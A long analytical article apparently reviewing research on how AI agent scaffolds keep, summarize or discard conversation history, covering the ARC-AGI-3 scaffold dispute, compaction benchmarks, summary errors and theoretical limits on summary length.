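The Standard harness of September may not have been the scaffold that OpenAI criticized in July. OpenAI described a record that contained brief notes and eventually lost its oldest messages. ARC Prize's September description and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* refer to notes that the model selects and carries forward throughout the game. These notes may remain after the messages around them are gone, which would give the model a small permanent memory, or they may be ordinary messages, in which case the oldest ones would still be lost in a long game.

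ARC Prize's descriptions don't settle this, because they cover the notes but not how the scaffold treats old messages. ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* mentions a 16-kilobyte limit, but that applies to the records the scaffold sends to its server, not to what the model sees.

Astra made good use of its notes either way, writing them in a compact notation it invented for the games. One entry recorded the level, the rotation of a mechanism and the lengths of its arms. Another listed an exact sequence of moves: extend one arm to 3, retract a second to 2, shorten the first to 1. Others recorded which grid coordinates operated which control. Such a note is more useful than the frames it replaces because it contains a rule that the model would otherwise have to infer again. On Kang and colleagues' trivia questions, the stronger model also coped better with a short history, and taking notes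 is one way to do that.

### Why scores near 100 percent hide the difference

Whether the stronger model loses more from a poor memory depends on whether the loss is measured in points or as a share of the better score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 25.0 points lower with the official scaffold than with OpenAI's, a loss of 65 percent. The stronger model, Astra at maximum effort, scored 35.9 points lower with the Standard harness than with the Provider Adapter, a loss of 36 percent.

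The ceiling makes the problem worse. Astra started at 62.7 percent, so it could gain at most 37.3 points, and it gained nearly all of them. The benchmark can't show whether the gap would be larger or smaller on harder games, where even good memory wouldn't bring Astra close to a perfect score.

The same thing happens in the table for Astra alone. All of its Provider Adapter scores lie between 96.7 and 99.9 percent, so each gap is roughly 100 minus the Standard score. Astra solves almost everything at any effort in the Provider Adapter runs, so they can't show how much better it plays at maximum effort. The gaps of 80.5 points at low effort and 35.9 at maximum therefore don't establish that the weaker setting loses more. Comparing the losses properly would require games hard enough for Provider Adapter scores to differ clearly between effort settings.

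The two experiments also used different sets of games. OpenAI ran Sol on the public games, while the table for Astra covers the semi-private ones. ARC Prize has made contradictory statements about which set is harder. In June, it said that it had designed the public games to be easier, but in a later version of its testing policy, it called them harder. Two models' scores fit the June statement. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.9 percent on the public games and 1.5 percent on the semi-private ones, and Sol's official scores were 13.3 percent and 7.8 percent.

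Several published comparisons didn't account for such differences. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3 percent with Opus 5's 30.2 percent, but Sol's score is for the public games with OpenAI's scaffold, while Opus 5's is from the official leaderboard, which uses the semi-private set. After Astra's release, its score of 99.9 percent circulated next to Sol's 7.8 percent. The Next Web also printed this comparison, then corrected it because only Sol's score came from the official scaffold. It gave the like-for-like scores as 62.7 percent for Astra and 7.8 percent for Sol. That is still a large improvement, although the comparison is only valid if the official scaffold didn't change in between.

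Scores near the maximum have since become a general problem. By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 100 percent for GPT-6.2, 99.09 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. It gives one score per model and doesn't name the scaffold. GPT-6 is listed at 99.95 percent, which matches Astra's result with the Provider Adapter, while GPT-5.6's 7.78 percent dates from July. A reader comparing OpenAI's scores would therefore mistake a change of scaffold for a large gain in ability.

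### The case for a provider-neutral scaffold

ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness for two main reasons. It gives every model the same minimal interface, so scores can be compared directly across companies. The foundation also believes that a future generally intelligent system should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The prompt contains all the information each game requires, and the model chooses what to write down.

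ARC Prize wanted its games to reveal, among other abilities, "memory compression", which it explains as distilling past states into future decisions. On this view, a service that summarizes the history performs part of the task that the benchmark is supposed to measure. This objection is weaker when the same model writes the summary, but outsiders can't read OpenAI's encrypted summaries or the private reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves. With visible notes, anyone who watches a replay can check what the model had inferred.

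Using a neutral scaffold also reduces the risk of tuning to the public games. A team that knows those games can build its knowledge into the prompts and tools, and the resulting scaffold may not help on other games. In one early test on a variant of a public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 percent without added tools and 97.1 percent with a scaffold from Duke. On another game, it scored 0 percent with or without the scaffold.

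Retained reasoning and compaction aren't tuning of this kind. In a reply to OpenAI reported by The Decoder, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet ruled out scaffolds that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that are open to all users of an API. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", which he found acceptable if evaluators report the settings and the cost. The Decoder took this as an admission that the official test had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. In the remarks it reported, Chollet didn't go quite that far, though he did allow the settings that OpenAI had used.

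Part of the dispute was whether ARC Prize had tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If it had, even the official scores weren't fully neutral. But identical interfaces wouldn't make the comparison neutral either, because a rule that keeps visible text and drops private text removes more from a model whose reasoning is private.

ARC Prize's policy is to test humans and AI with the same procedure as far as possible. The human testers had no scratch pad, but they could remember what they had just been thinking. A scaffold that erases a model's reasoning after each move therefore gives the model a handicap that no human tester had. Compaction is harder to judge by this standard, because people also remember only the gist of a long game.

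Someone who wants to know how well models keep their own notes can use the Standard harness. A developer who plans to use Astra with OpenAI's ordinary settings would learn more from the Provider Adapter, which, according to The Next Web, relies on documented features that any developer can call. ARC Prize decided to publish and label both scores. OpenAI recommends that people comparing models rely on tests with its own production settings. It says it previously traced low scores on another public benchmark to a scaffold that dropped reasoning, but it doesn't name the benchmark or give the scores.

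### Near-perfect scores with code tools

Other teams scored even higher with Claude Opus 5, whose official result was 30.16 percent. Their scaffolds changed too many things at once for these scores to count as further evidence about memory.

NVIDIA connected the model to AVO, its general-purpose coding agent, which it had first demonstrated on software engineering and on optimizing code for graphics processors. AVO has a memory that persists across context windows and a supervisor that steps in when the agent stops making progress. It scored 100 percent on the public games. VISTA, a different scaffold for the same benchmark, also completed all 183 levels with Opus 5 but needed 7,542 actions, 14 percent more than AVO. NVIDIA suspects that memory may have contributed to the difference, but warns that neither this comparison nor the one with the official score is a controlled test, because the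 systems also differed in how they showed the grid and managed context. The official score was also for a different reasoning setting and for the semi-private games rather than the public ones.

Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a scaffold that keeps the history almost entirely outside the prompt. After each action, the scaffold writes the current board to one file and adds it to a log in another. When an agent runs out of planned moves, the scaffold creates a new agent with instructions and a short prompt. The new agent searches the log, writes scripts to analyze the game, and saves its next moves to a file. The agents wrote 734 scripts over the 25 public games.

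This is a nearly pure example of recoverable removal, because each new agent starts without the earlier conversation but can search the complete record of the game. The agents still completed every level. The design also saves tokens. Strands based its scaffold on a method called PRO-LONG, which keeps an external log and used between 4.2 and 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than two specialized scaffolds with similar scores.

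This isn't a test of memory alone because the scripts can do things that neither notes nor retained reasoning can, such as search for a path through a maze. When ARC Prize gave Astra the same kind of tools, the model wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs for combat and for moving patrols, and another that compared its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of a model and its tools, and points out that its human testers had no code interpreter. An experiment to isolate the effect of history would have to give an agent these tools in every condition and vary only its access to the log.

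## What does a summary fail to carry forward?

OpenAI compared summarizing old turns with deleting them on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Summaries also lose information, and how much that matters depends on what the agent can still find elsewhere. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) stopped agents partway through tasks they had already solved, replaced the history with a summary and let them continue.

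### Stopping an agent partway

The benchmark has 200 tasks: 79 hard web-search questions from BrowseComp, 96 bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified and 25 office tasks from an internal suite. An agent attempted each candidate task three times, and the researchers kept only those it solved every time in at least eight turns. For each task, they picked one successful run and cut it after 25, 50 or 75 percent of its actions.

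A model then summarized everything before the cut, using about 10 percent as many characters as the original. The agent received its original instructions, the summary and the environment as it stood at the cut. If the successful run had *T* actions and the cut came after action *b*, the agent could take at most *T* − *b* more actions.

Twelve models wrote summaries, but Claude Opus 4.8 always continued the search and coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 in Codex always continued the office work. Differences between the summarizers' scores therefore reflect their summaries. The table shows the share of tasks completed after the cut for the four best summarizers and the weakest.

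| Summarizer | Search | Coding | Office | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.0% | 81.2% | 40.0% | 68.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57.0% | 75.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 50.6% | 79.2% | 32.0% | 62.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.9% | 76.0% | 20.0% | 59.5% |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 31.6% | 67.7% | 8.0% | 46.0% |
| Average of all twelve | 43.2% | 74.2% | 32.0% | 56.7% |

This is much harsher than ordinary compaction. At the earliest cut, an average coding history had only 2,300 tokens, so the summary was limited to about 230 tokens. No recent turns were kept in full, unlike in Lindenbauer and colleagues' tests. Even the complete office runs averaged 122,800 tokens, less than the 150,000 at which Anthropic's service starts to summarize by default.

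Chen and colleagues also asked three models for longer summaries, up to 80 percent of the history's length, but they measured only how long the summaries were and didn't run agents on them. The summaries often fell well short of the target. On office histories, the typical summary was 12 to 14 percent of the original length, whether the target was 20 percent or 80 percent. So even when a scaffold has room for a fuller summary, requesting one may not produce it.

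### What an uncut run would score

It is tempting to read 56.7 percent as a loss of 43 points, since the agent had solved every task three times. But three successes don't guarantee a fourth. If all success rates from 0 to 100 percent were equally likely beforehand, the expected success rate after three successes in three attempts would be:

```
(3 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 80%
```

The true figure may well be higher, because agents tend to solve some tasks almost always and others almost never. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) provides data for a rough check. With full history, GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in 84.1 percent of its attempts on AppWorld and solved 78.6 percent of the tasks in all three runs. Fitting a beta distribution, a standard curve for success rates, to those two figures implies that about 98 percent of the tasks solved three times would be solved again. The selection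 of tasks could therefore account for anything from a few points to about 20.

The action limit probably matters more. The number of actions an agent needs varies from run to run, so an agent resumed with its full history could also need more actions than the original run had left. In each of the three domains, more than 91 percent of failed runs ended because the agent had used up its actions.

One of the benchmark's own tests shows how tight the action limit is. When some agents restarted a search task from the beginning, with three quarters of the actions in the original run, they succeeded only 26.9 percent of the time, even though they had no earlier history to lose. Coding agents that restarted with the original files and the same limit succeeded 48.5 percent of the time. An agent that resumed a run with its full history would do better, since it would already have made some progress.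 Chen and colleagues did not test that condition, so the benchmark can't show how much of the 43 points the summaries caused.

It is also somewhat unclear how the scores were calculated. The paper describes each one as an average over three continuations, but eleven of the twelve overall scores correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 200. That would be unlikely for averages of three, so each task may have contributed only a single success or failure.

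Comparisons within the benchmark are safer because all summarizers faced the same cuts and limits. The 95 percent confidence intervals for Claude Opus 5 (62.0 to 74.5 percent) and Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro (40.0 to 52.5 percent) do not overlap, so the quality of the summary clearly matters.

### State in the environment and state in the history

Later cuts had opposite effects on search and coding. To find out why, Chen and colleagues also ran agents with neither the history nor a summary. In these runs, the coding agents started either from the files as they stood at the cut or from the original files.

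| Condition | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, no history | 26.9% | 15.4% | 7.4% |
| Search, summary | 52.9% | 42.6% | 34.6% |
| Coding, no history, original files | 48.5% | 35.5% | 15.6% |
| Coding, no history, files at the cut | 66.7% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| Coding, summary, files at the cut | 64.0% | 72.7% | 86.1% |

A coding agent's edits survive the loss of its history because they are in the repository. At the 75 percent cut, keeping the edited files raised the success rate of agents with no history from 15.6 to 71.9 percent, and adding the summary raised it another 14 points. At the 25 percent cut, the summary didn't help. Agents without it did slightly better, but by less than one task out of 33.

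A search agent saves none of its work on the web, so its history is the only record of which candidates it has found, which it has ruled out, and why. As the run goes on, this evidence accumulates and the agent has fewer actions left to gather it again if it is lost.

A summary added 26 or 27 points to the search score at every cut, so late summaries were worth about as much as early ones, even though scores fell at later cuts both with a summary and without any history. But a complete handover should have added more at later cuts, when an agent without it was further behind, so the summaries didn't keep up with the growing amount of evidence that the agent needed.

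The coding tasks also support this explanation. Agents that had edited at least one file before the cut succeeded 86.9 percent of the time, compared with 53.0 percent for those that had not. The share of tasks in which the agent had already edited a file rose from 30 percent at the first cut to 88 percent at the last, which accounts for most of the rise in coding scores. Tasks that allow an early edit may also be easier, so the edit itself may not explain the whole gap. Among agents that had edited a file, having run tests before the cut made almost no difference.

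Coding progress that the agent hasn't written to a file is as easily lost as search evidence. In one task, SymPy, a Python library for algebra, dropped a factor from an expression because it took a derivative with respect to the first variable only. Before the summary, the agent had found the cause and a helper function that could differentiate with respect to any variable, but it hadn't changed any code. Eight of the twelve summaries named the helper, and with four of those the agent fixed the bug within its eight remaining actions. With the four summaries that didn't name the helper, the agent had to find it again and never finished.

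The hotel-bill and trivia experiments fit the same distinction: the agent could reread the form, but the trivia answers existed only in the conversation.

A summary's timing therefore matters as well as its length. *BrowseComp* agents can make hundreds of tool calls on one question, and a scaffold that summarizes at fixed intervals may interrupt them in the middle of a subgoal. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a run in which such a summary erased four facts the agent had already verified, so the agent had to guess. For a coding agent, it would be safer to summarize after the agent has saved its current change.

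### Missing facts and false certainty

Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol list everything in each history that the agent would need to continue, an average of 28 items, and then compare each summary with the list. The summaries preserved 69.1 percent of the items, omitted 25.3 percent (about seven per summary) and distorted 5.6 percent (one or two per summary).

The researchers sorted the errors into six types. A summary can leave out an important fact (critical omission), reopen or drop a question the agent had settled (lost resolution), or misreport what the agent has finished or still has to do (progress loss). It can also distort what it keeps by contradicting the evidence, presenting a guess as a conclusion, or changing the goal or its constraints.

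Different summary errors were associated with different agent behavior. Among failed continuations, agents repeated finished work 18.2 percentage points more often when the summary had a critical omission, and 13.8 points more often when it misreported progress. They acted on unverified guesses 10.5 points more often when the summary changed a goal or constraint, and 7.3 points more often when it contained false facts.

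These figures don't show how often errors lead to failure, because they leave out successful continuations. At least one error type appeared in 85.8 percent of the failures where the agent ran out of actions and 92.5 percent of those where it stopped early. But successful agents may have had faulty summaries nearly as often, since the average summary omitted a quarter of the listed items. The link between distortion and stopping early is also statistically weaker than the one between omission and repeated work. The published percentages imply that the agent stopped early in only 67 failures. A guess was presented as a conclusion in 56.7 percent of these and 46.0 percent of the other failures, a difference that could be due to chance.

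One question, for example, was about a school founded in the 1990s through the merger of a girls' and a boys' school and given a Latin name. Just before the cut, the agent found Emmanuel College in Australia, which was formed by such a merger but has a Hebrew name. In the original run, the agent kept looking and eventually found the right school. GLM 5.3 Flash wrote a summary with the heading "Answer Identified". The agent that received this summary made one more check and submitted the wrong answer on its second action, although it had 31 available.

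A summary with the right facts can still mislead an agent. Another question was about a seven-author article on a trial that had excluded 63 people. The agent had found an article with the right number of exclusions but eight authors, and had moved on. All twelve summaries gave the number of authors. Three also made clear that the agent had rejected the article, and one just listed the discrepancy. The agent answered correctly after all four. The other eight left open whether the article might still be the right one. After five of those eight, the agent used all 39 of its remaining actions without completing the task, often investigating that article again.

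These twelve summaries would score nearly the same on a count of preserved facts. But to continue efficiently, the agent also needs to know which possibilities it has ruled out and which it still has to check.

Summarizing can also improve on the original history. In the longest search run, 145 turns had produced about 700,000 characters, mostly search results, and no answer. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary included two results that the agent had never followed up. With that summary, the agent confirmed the answer in three actions, whereas the original run had needed another 49. Ten of the other eleven summaries didn't mention the key article, but the agent still reached the right answer in 9 to 30 actions.

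### Plans that the summarizer adds

Some of the distortions come from the instructions that scaffolds give their summarizers. Min and Chen collected 29 such instructions from widely used agent systems and found that 21 included a request for decisions or next steps. A summarizer that follows such a request has to work out what the agent should do next and can get it wrong. The agent then cannot distinguish the summarizer's plan from a fact that a tool returned.

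Min and Chen studied this in summaries from OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, running GPT-5.6 Luna on 90 AppWorld training tasks. They counted an entry as supported if its content came from a tool output or the previous summary. A separate model called Jev, which returns a probability instead of text, judged whether each of the 26,881 entries was supported.

| Section of the summary | Entries without support |
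|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 21.0% |
| Open to-dos | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 86.1% |
| All entries | 17.9% |

The table overstates the problem in the last two sections because this definition doesn't count the user's instruction as a source, so an entry that correctly repeats a request counts as unsupported. Jev also recognized only 64.2 percent of the supported entries in a sample with known labels, so the table's percentages are upper limits on the share of unsupported entries.

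The failed runs are better evidence that added plans cause harm. Min and Chen traced each of 35 failures to the action that caused it. In 29, the agent was carrying out a specific entry in its summary. Of these entries, 22 had no support in any tool output, and 3 contradicted a tool output. In one task, a user asked the agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The summarizer turned this into a to-do to send the movie list, and the agent sent every title in the user's notes, including ones the friend hadn't asked for.

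The proposed remedy, source-judged compaction, deletes the unsupported entries and leaves the rest unchanged. The judge compares each entry with what has already happened, so it doesn't need to predict what the agent will need later. This check has to be repeated after every summary because the summarizer keeps adding new unsupported plans. Only a fifth of the unsupported decisions and to-dos carried over to the next summary, but each new summary still had about four of them.

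Min and Chen then tested the method on the AppWorld test tasks and OfficeBench, with small context limits that forced the scaffold to shorten the history during each task. Unlike CompAct-Bench, their tests include a control that keeps the full history. The scores are averages over three runs.

| Benchmark and model | Full history | Rolling truncation | Summary | Pruned summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
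| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.1% | 53.2% | 76.8% | 82.1% |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 85.3% | 62.7% | 74.8% | 78.0% |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.1% | 62.1% | 78.9% | 80.0% |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 82.1% | 68.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% |

Ordinary summaries lowered scores by 3 to 11 points in three of the four cases and raised them by 2 in the fourth. These losses are far smaller than the apparent 43-point loss in CompAct-Bench. The tasks differ, and so does the agent's freedom to make up for lost information. With summaries, GPT-5.6 Luna took an average of 18.6 steps on AppWorld instead of 12.1, and CompAct-Bench would often have prevented those extra steps. Because of them, summarizing used 16.1 percent more total tokens than keeping the full history in that case.

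Pruning recovered most of the loss for GPT-5.6 Luna on AppWorld and about a third of it for MiniMax-M3. It improved consistency more than average accuracy. The share of AppWorld tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved in all three runs fell from 78.6 percent with full history to 64.3 percent with summaries, and pruning raised it to 73.2 percent.

Most of the entries the method removes are correct. In the labeled sample, 90.6 percent of unsupported entries were correct, compared with 92.2 percent of supported ones. A likely reason pruning still helps is that many correct but unsupported entries only repeat the task, which stays in the prompt. Deleting them loses little information, while deleting a wrong plan prevents a mistake. This explanation would not hold in a long conversation where the user's earlier messages had disappeared from the prompt, a case Min and Chen haven't tested.

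Pruning can hurt performance even when the task remains visible. In one AppWorld task, it deleted a correct note that a text message should go only to newly registered recipients. GPT-5.6 Luna recovered this restriction from the instructions, but MiniMax-M3 failed in two of three runs.

### Limits for any summarizer

Better models and instructions can reduce these errors, but no summarizer can fit unlimited detail into a fixed length. Tirmazi and colleagues formalize this limit by describing compaction as a game. The summarizer sees the whole history and writes a message of at most *B* bits. A question arrives only afterward, and the model has to answer it from the message alone.

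Summarizing a history without knowing what will be asked about it is equivalent to one-way communication, a well-studied problem in computer science. Alice has some data, Bob has a question about it, and Alice may send Bob a single message without knowing the question. Alice corresponds to the summarizer and Bob to the model that reads the summary, so any strategy for one problem also works for the other. The shortest summary that keeps errors below a given rate is therefore exactly as long as the shortest message that does so. Known minimum lengths for such messages apply to every summarizer, however capable.

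Suppose a coding agent has listed the 500 outside packages that a project uses, chosen from a million that exist. Later, someone asks whether any of them appears on a new list of packages with security flaws. To answer every such question correctly, the agent needs a summary that identifies all 500, which takes at least 500 × log₂(1,000,000 / 500), or about 5,500 bits. Listing the packages by number would take 10,000 bits, so even a perfect summary saves less than half the space.

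The theory also shows that writing new text can take less space than copying parts of the old. Suppose a history mentions some of 1,024 known items, and the model has to remember exactly which ones. Naming an item takes 10 bits, so a method that can only keep or drop items may need 10,240 bits. A summarizer that can write anything needs one yes-or-no bit per item, or 1,024 in total. But it can also add plans that the history doesn't support, which a method that only copies can't do.

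Tirmazi and colleagues then measured how close a real service comes to the limit. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a list of 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, and had Anthropic's service compact it. They stated in the instructions that all later questions would ask whether a given address was on the list. In each of three runs, they asked 200 such questions, half of them about addresses on the list.

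With the full list in its context, the model got 2 percent of the questions wrong. After compaction, it got 50.5, 53.5 and 55.5 percent wrong in the three runs, no better than guessing. The summaries described general features of the list, such as its many fake login pages, and included a statement that the model would have to guess.

Some of these errors were unavoidable at that length. The summaries had only about 14,000 bits, or roughly 1,800 characters. For a list of *N* entries, the lowest possible error rate in this test is:

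```
error = ½ × 2^(−B/N)
```

With *B* at 14,000 and *N* at 15,000, the formula gives an error rate of about 26 percent. A Bloom filter of the same size, a standard data structure that records set membership compactly and sometimes gives a false yes, would get about a third wrong. By the same formula, reducing the error to 2 percent would take at least 70,000 bits, or about 9 kilobytes, which is much smaller than the original list. The information could fit, but it would have to be in a code that a program can calculate easily and a language model probably can't write out reliably.

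The test is deliberately difficult. An agent rarely needs to remember 15,000 unrelated entries equally well, and a summarizer that can predict the next question can drop most entries unrelated to it. The experiment also covers only one model and one service. But it tests a single summary, which is the easiest case, because losses add up when a long session needs several.

The minimum lengths apply only if the summary is the agent's only source of information. An agent that has edited files in a repository can reread them, so the summary doesn't have to repeat their contents. If the agent had saved the 15,000 addresses to a file before compaction, the summary would have needed only the file's name, and the agent could have answered each question exactly with a single search.

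## Can strong models do without their full history?

Belcak and colleagues make the strongest case against long histories. They kept the prompts of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol below 50,000 tokens, and in some tests below 10,000, yet both models solved about as many tasks as they did with their full history.

### Frequent compaction

The experiments used a very simple scaffold in which the agent issues one shell command at a time. With frequent compaction, the model works until the conversation reaches a threshold and then writes a handoff note. The scaffold discards the conversation, including the latest turns, and starts a new one from the original task and the note.

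Each setting has two limits. At 16K/12K, for example, the scaffold prompts the model to write the note when the conversation reaches 12,000 tokens and caps the conversation at 16,000, which leaves about 4,000 tokens for the note.

The instructions are to record exact file paths and values, changes made, tests run, failed approaches and remaining steps, and to separate observations from unverified ideas. Belcak and colleagues found that a note preserved accuracy better when it selected facts for the remaining work than when it summarized the whole history evenly. A note like this could prevent some of the errors Chen and colleagues found in summaries, such as reopened questions and guesses presented as conclusions.

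The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. Besides two sets of bug fixes, it covers Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 command-line tasks), FRAMES (824 questions that each require facts from 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles), BFCLv3 (200 long episodes of tool use) and τ²-bench (184 customer-service tasks with a simulated user). A dash marks a setting the researchers did not test.

| Benchmark and model | Full history | 48K/36K | 32K/24K | 24K/18K | 16K/12K | 12K/8K | 8K/6K |
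|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.5 | 70.0 | 73.6 | 72.0 | 74.8 | 68.8 | – | – |
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4 | 88.8 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 84.6 | – | – |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.5 | 66.3 | 68.0 | 67.0 | 66.0 | 64.3 | – | – |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.3 | 80.0 | 78.7 | 78.7 | 77.7 | – | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Opus 4.5 | 47.2 | 50.6 | 52.8 | 50.6 | 48.3 | – | – |
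| Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6 | 88.8 | 86.5 | 85.4 | 85.4 | – | – |
| FRAMES, Opus 4.5 | 81.0 | 79.7 | 79.4 | 77.3 | 79.6 | – | – |
| FRAMES, GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.2 | 88.7 | 88.0 | 86.9 | 87.1 | – | – |
| BFCLv3, Opus 4.5 | 62.0 | – | – | 64.0 | 61.5 | 62.5 | – |
| BFCLv3, GPT-5.6 Sol | 39.5 | – | – | 39.0 | 39.0 | 39.5 | – |
| τ²-bench, Opus 4.5 | 79.3 | – | – | – | 79.3 | 78.2 | 78.8 |
| τ²-bench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.9 | – | – | – | 74.5 | 77.2 | 73.9 |

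Each model has 22 scores with compaction. Opus 4.5 lost more than two points in only one of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol in five.

Belcak and colleagues give no confidence intervals. If the runs are independent, the difference between two scores has a margin of error of roughly 4 to 6 points on SWE-bench Verified and 10 to 15 on Terminal-Bench, so most of the changes in the table, including the gains, could be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 4.4 points on SWE-bench Verified at 48K/36K, but at least half of its runs at that setting ended before the first compaction. At 16K/12K, where compaction was much more common, it gained only 0.2 points.

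### Tasks that lost accuracy

FRAMES was the clear exception. Both models scored lower at every setting, and two of GPT-5.6 Sol's drops (3.3 and 3.1 points) were slightly larger than chance would easily explain.

Opus 4.5 lost 3.7 points overall at 24K/18K, but at least half the questions never triggered a compaction. If compaction caused the whole loss, the model lost more than seven points on the questions that did.

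This fits the earlier finding that summaries work less well for search agents than for coding agents, because a search agent's evidence for a FRAMES answer exists only in its history.

The other losses were smaller. At 16K/12K, Opus 4.5 lost 2.0 points on SWE-bench Multilingual and GPT-5.6 Sol lost 1.6. GPT-5.6 Sol also solved two fewer Terminal-Bench tasks at each of the two tightest settings.

Open-weight models lost more. At 16K/12K, four of the five that Belcak and colleagues tested lost between 3.6 and 13.4 points on SWE-bench Verified. The fifth, Qwen 3 Coder Next, fell from 53.0 to 3.6 percent, mostly because its wordy turns left too little room for progress between compactions. Step 3.7 Flash and Opus 4.5 both solved 70.0 percent with full history, but Step 3.7 Flash dropped to 56.6 percent and Opus 4.5 only to 68.8. So two models that fix bugs equally well with full history can differ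 widely in how well they continue from a short note. The open models ran in compressed versions on a small machine, which may have contributed to the difference.

### Length and cost of the runs

Few of these tasks produce a long history. With nothing removed, the median SWE-bench Verified conversation reached 32,000 tokens with Opus 4.5 and 18,000 with GPT-5.6 Sol. On FRAMES, the medians were 14,000 and 10,000. The scores are good evidence that most such tasks don't need a long context, but they are little evidence of how compaction affects runs of 200,000 tokens, where it removes the most.

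The agents could also redo lost work. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Sol generated 71 percent more output tokens at 16K/12K than with full history, partly because it had to write the notes. CompAct-Bench, which allowed no extra actions, found much larger apparent losses.

Whether compaction saves money depends on how providers set their prices. Belcak and colleagues estimate that it would cut the cost of the runs by a factor of 2.2 to 8.8 if providers charged less per token for short context windows, to reflect the lower cost of generating those tokens. At list prices, GPT-5.6 Sol cost more with compaction in 21 of its 22 settings, while Opus 4.5 cost less in 15.

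### One action per context

In the most extreme version, the model takes one action, receives the result and updates a written description of the state of the work. The next prompt contains only the task and that description. The largest prompt in a typical run had 7,000 to 9,000 tokens.

| Benchmark and model | Full history | One action per context |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.5 | 70.0% | 70.2% |
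| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 82.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Opus 4.5 | 47.2% | 51.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 84.3% |

The largest loss was 3.3 points, or three tasks out of 89. But both benchmarks suit this method, because the agent's work stays in the files between actions. Belcak and colleagues did not test the method on FRAMES, where the description would have to contain all the evidence.

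### Information that the agent can look up

Compaction has to fail on some tasks, and Belcak and colleagues give an example. An agent repeatedly calls a tool that tosses a coin and reports the outcome, and much later it needs the result of one particular toss. The tosses follow no pattern, so a note of limited length eventually runs out of room for them, and the agent has to guess.

A scaffold can solve this problem by saving every message and giving the agent a tool to search them. Belcak and colleagues therefore distinguish information that must be in the prompt from information the agent can retrieve when needed. They think an agent may well need its history, but not all of it in the prompt.

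This works best when the agent knows what it is missing. An agent asked about toss 312 knows where to look, but the cleanup task in the earlier payments-schema example includes no such hint. Belcak and colleagues concede that some tasks may benefit from a long context. They also point out that sessions with a human are harder to compact, because the note has to cover requests the human hasn't made yet.

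### More steps in long searches

On hard search questions, removing history can raise scores considerably. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) compares several strategies on BrowseComp. The model's context window was 128,000 tokens, and more than a fifth of the test cases exceeded it. The scaffold removed history whenever a run had used 80 percent of the window.

| Strategy | Correct answers |
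|---|---|
| No removal | 51.4% |
| Summarize the history and continue | 60.2% |
| Discard all earlier tool calls | 67.6% |

If none of the history is removed, a run that fills the context window ends without an answer. Removing some of it lets the agent keep searching, and with summaries the average run grew to 364 steps.

*Beyond Turn Limits* (2025) shows how much of such a gain can come from having room for more rounds. Without removal, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B answered 9.0 percent of BrowseComp questions in a context window of 32,000 tokens, 23.7 percent in 64,000 and 30.3 percent in 128,000. With a sliding window that removed older parts of the history, it answered 33.3 percent at all three sizes, because even the smallest context window then had room for nearly all of the 100 rounds allowed. Removal thus added 24.3 points in the smallest context window but only 3.0 in the largest.

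Agents also stop long before the window is full. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that models often did this, either giving up or submitting a wrong answer they had called uncertain. The table shows the paper's results for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on 100 BrowseComp questions, averaged over five runs. "No answer" means that the agent reached the context limit or the 100-turn limit.

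| Rule | Correct | Tool calls | Gave up or unsure and wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 35.0% | 21.7 | 53.4% | 0.0% |
| Masking, last three turns | 43.8% | 40.5 | 33.8% | 4.2% |
| Discard all tool outputs except the last | 44.6% | 40.8 | 19.4% | 17.0% |
| Summary at 32,000 tokens | 46.6% | 57.7 | 2.4% | 38.0% |
| Subagents that return only summaries | 54.0% | 57.4 | 6.4% | 30.4% |

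With full history, no run reached either limit, so a lack of room can't explain the low score. Deleting history made the agent search about twice as long or longer. Asking it to continue with its history intact barely lowered the share of runs that gave up or were unsure and wrong, from 53.4 to 53.0 percent. Xia and colleagues attribute the early stops to the record of failed searches that builds up in the prompt. Deleting that record helps by making the agent search longer, so its benefit is hard to separate from that of extra steps.

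Feng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSwing*, separate the two by splitting the score into two factors:

```
share correct = share finished
              × share of finished answers that are correct
```

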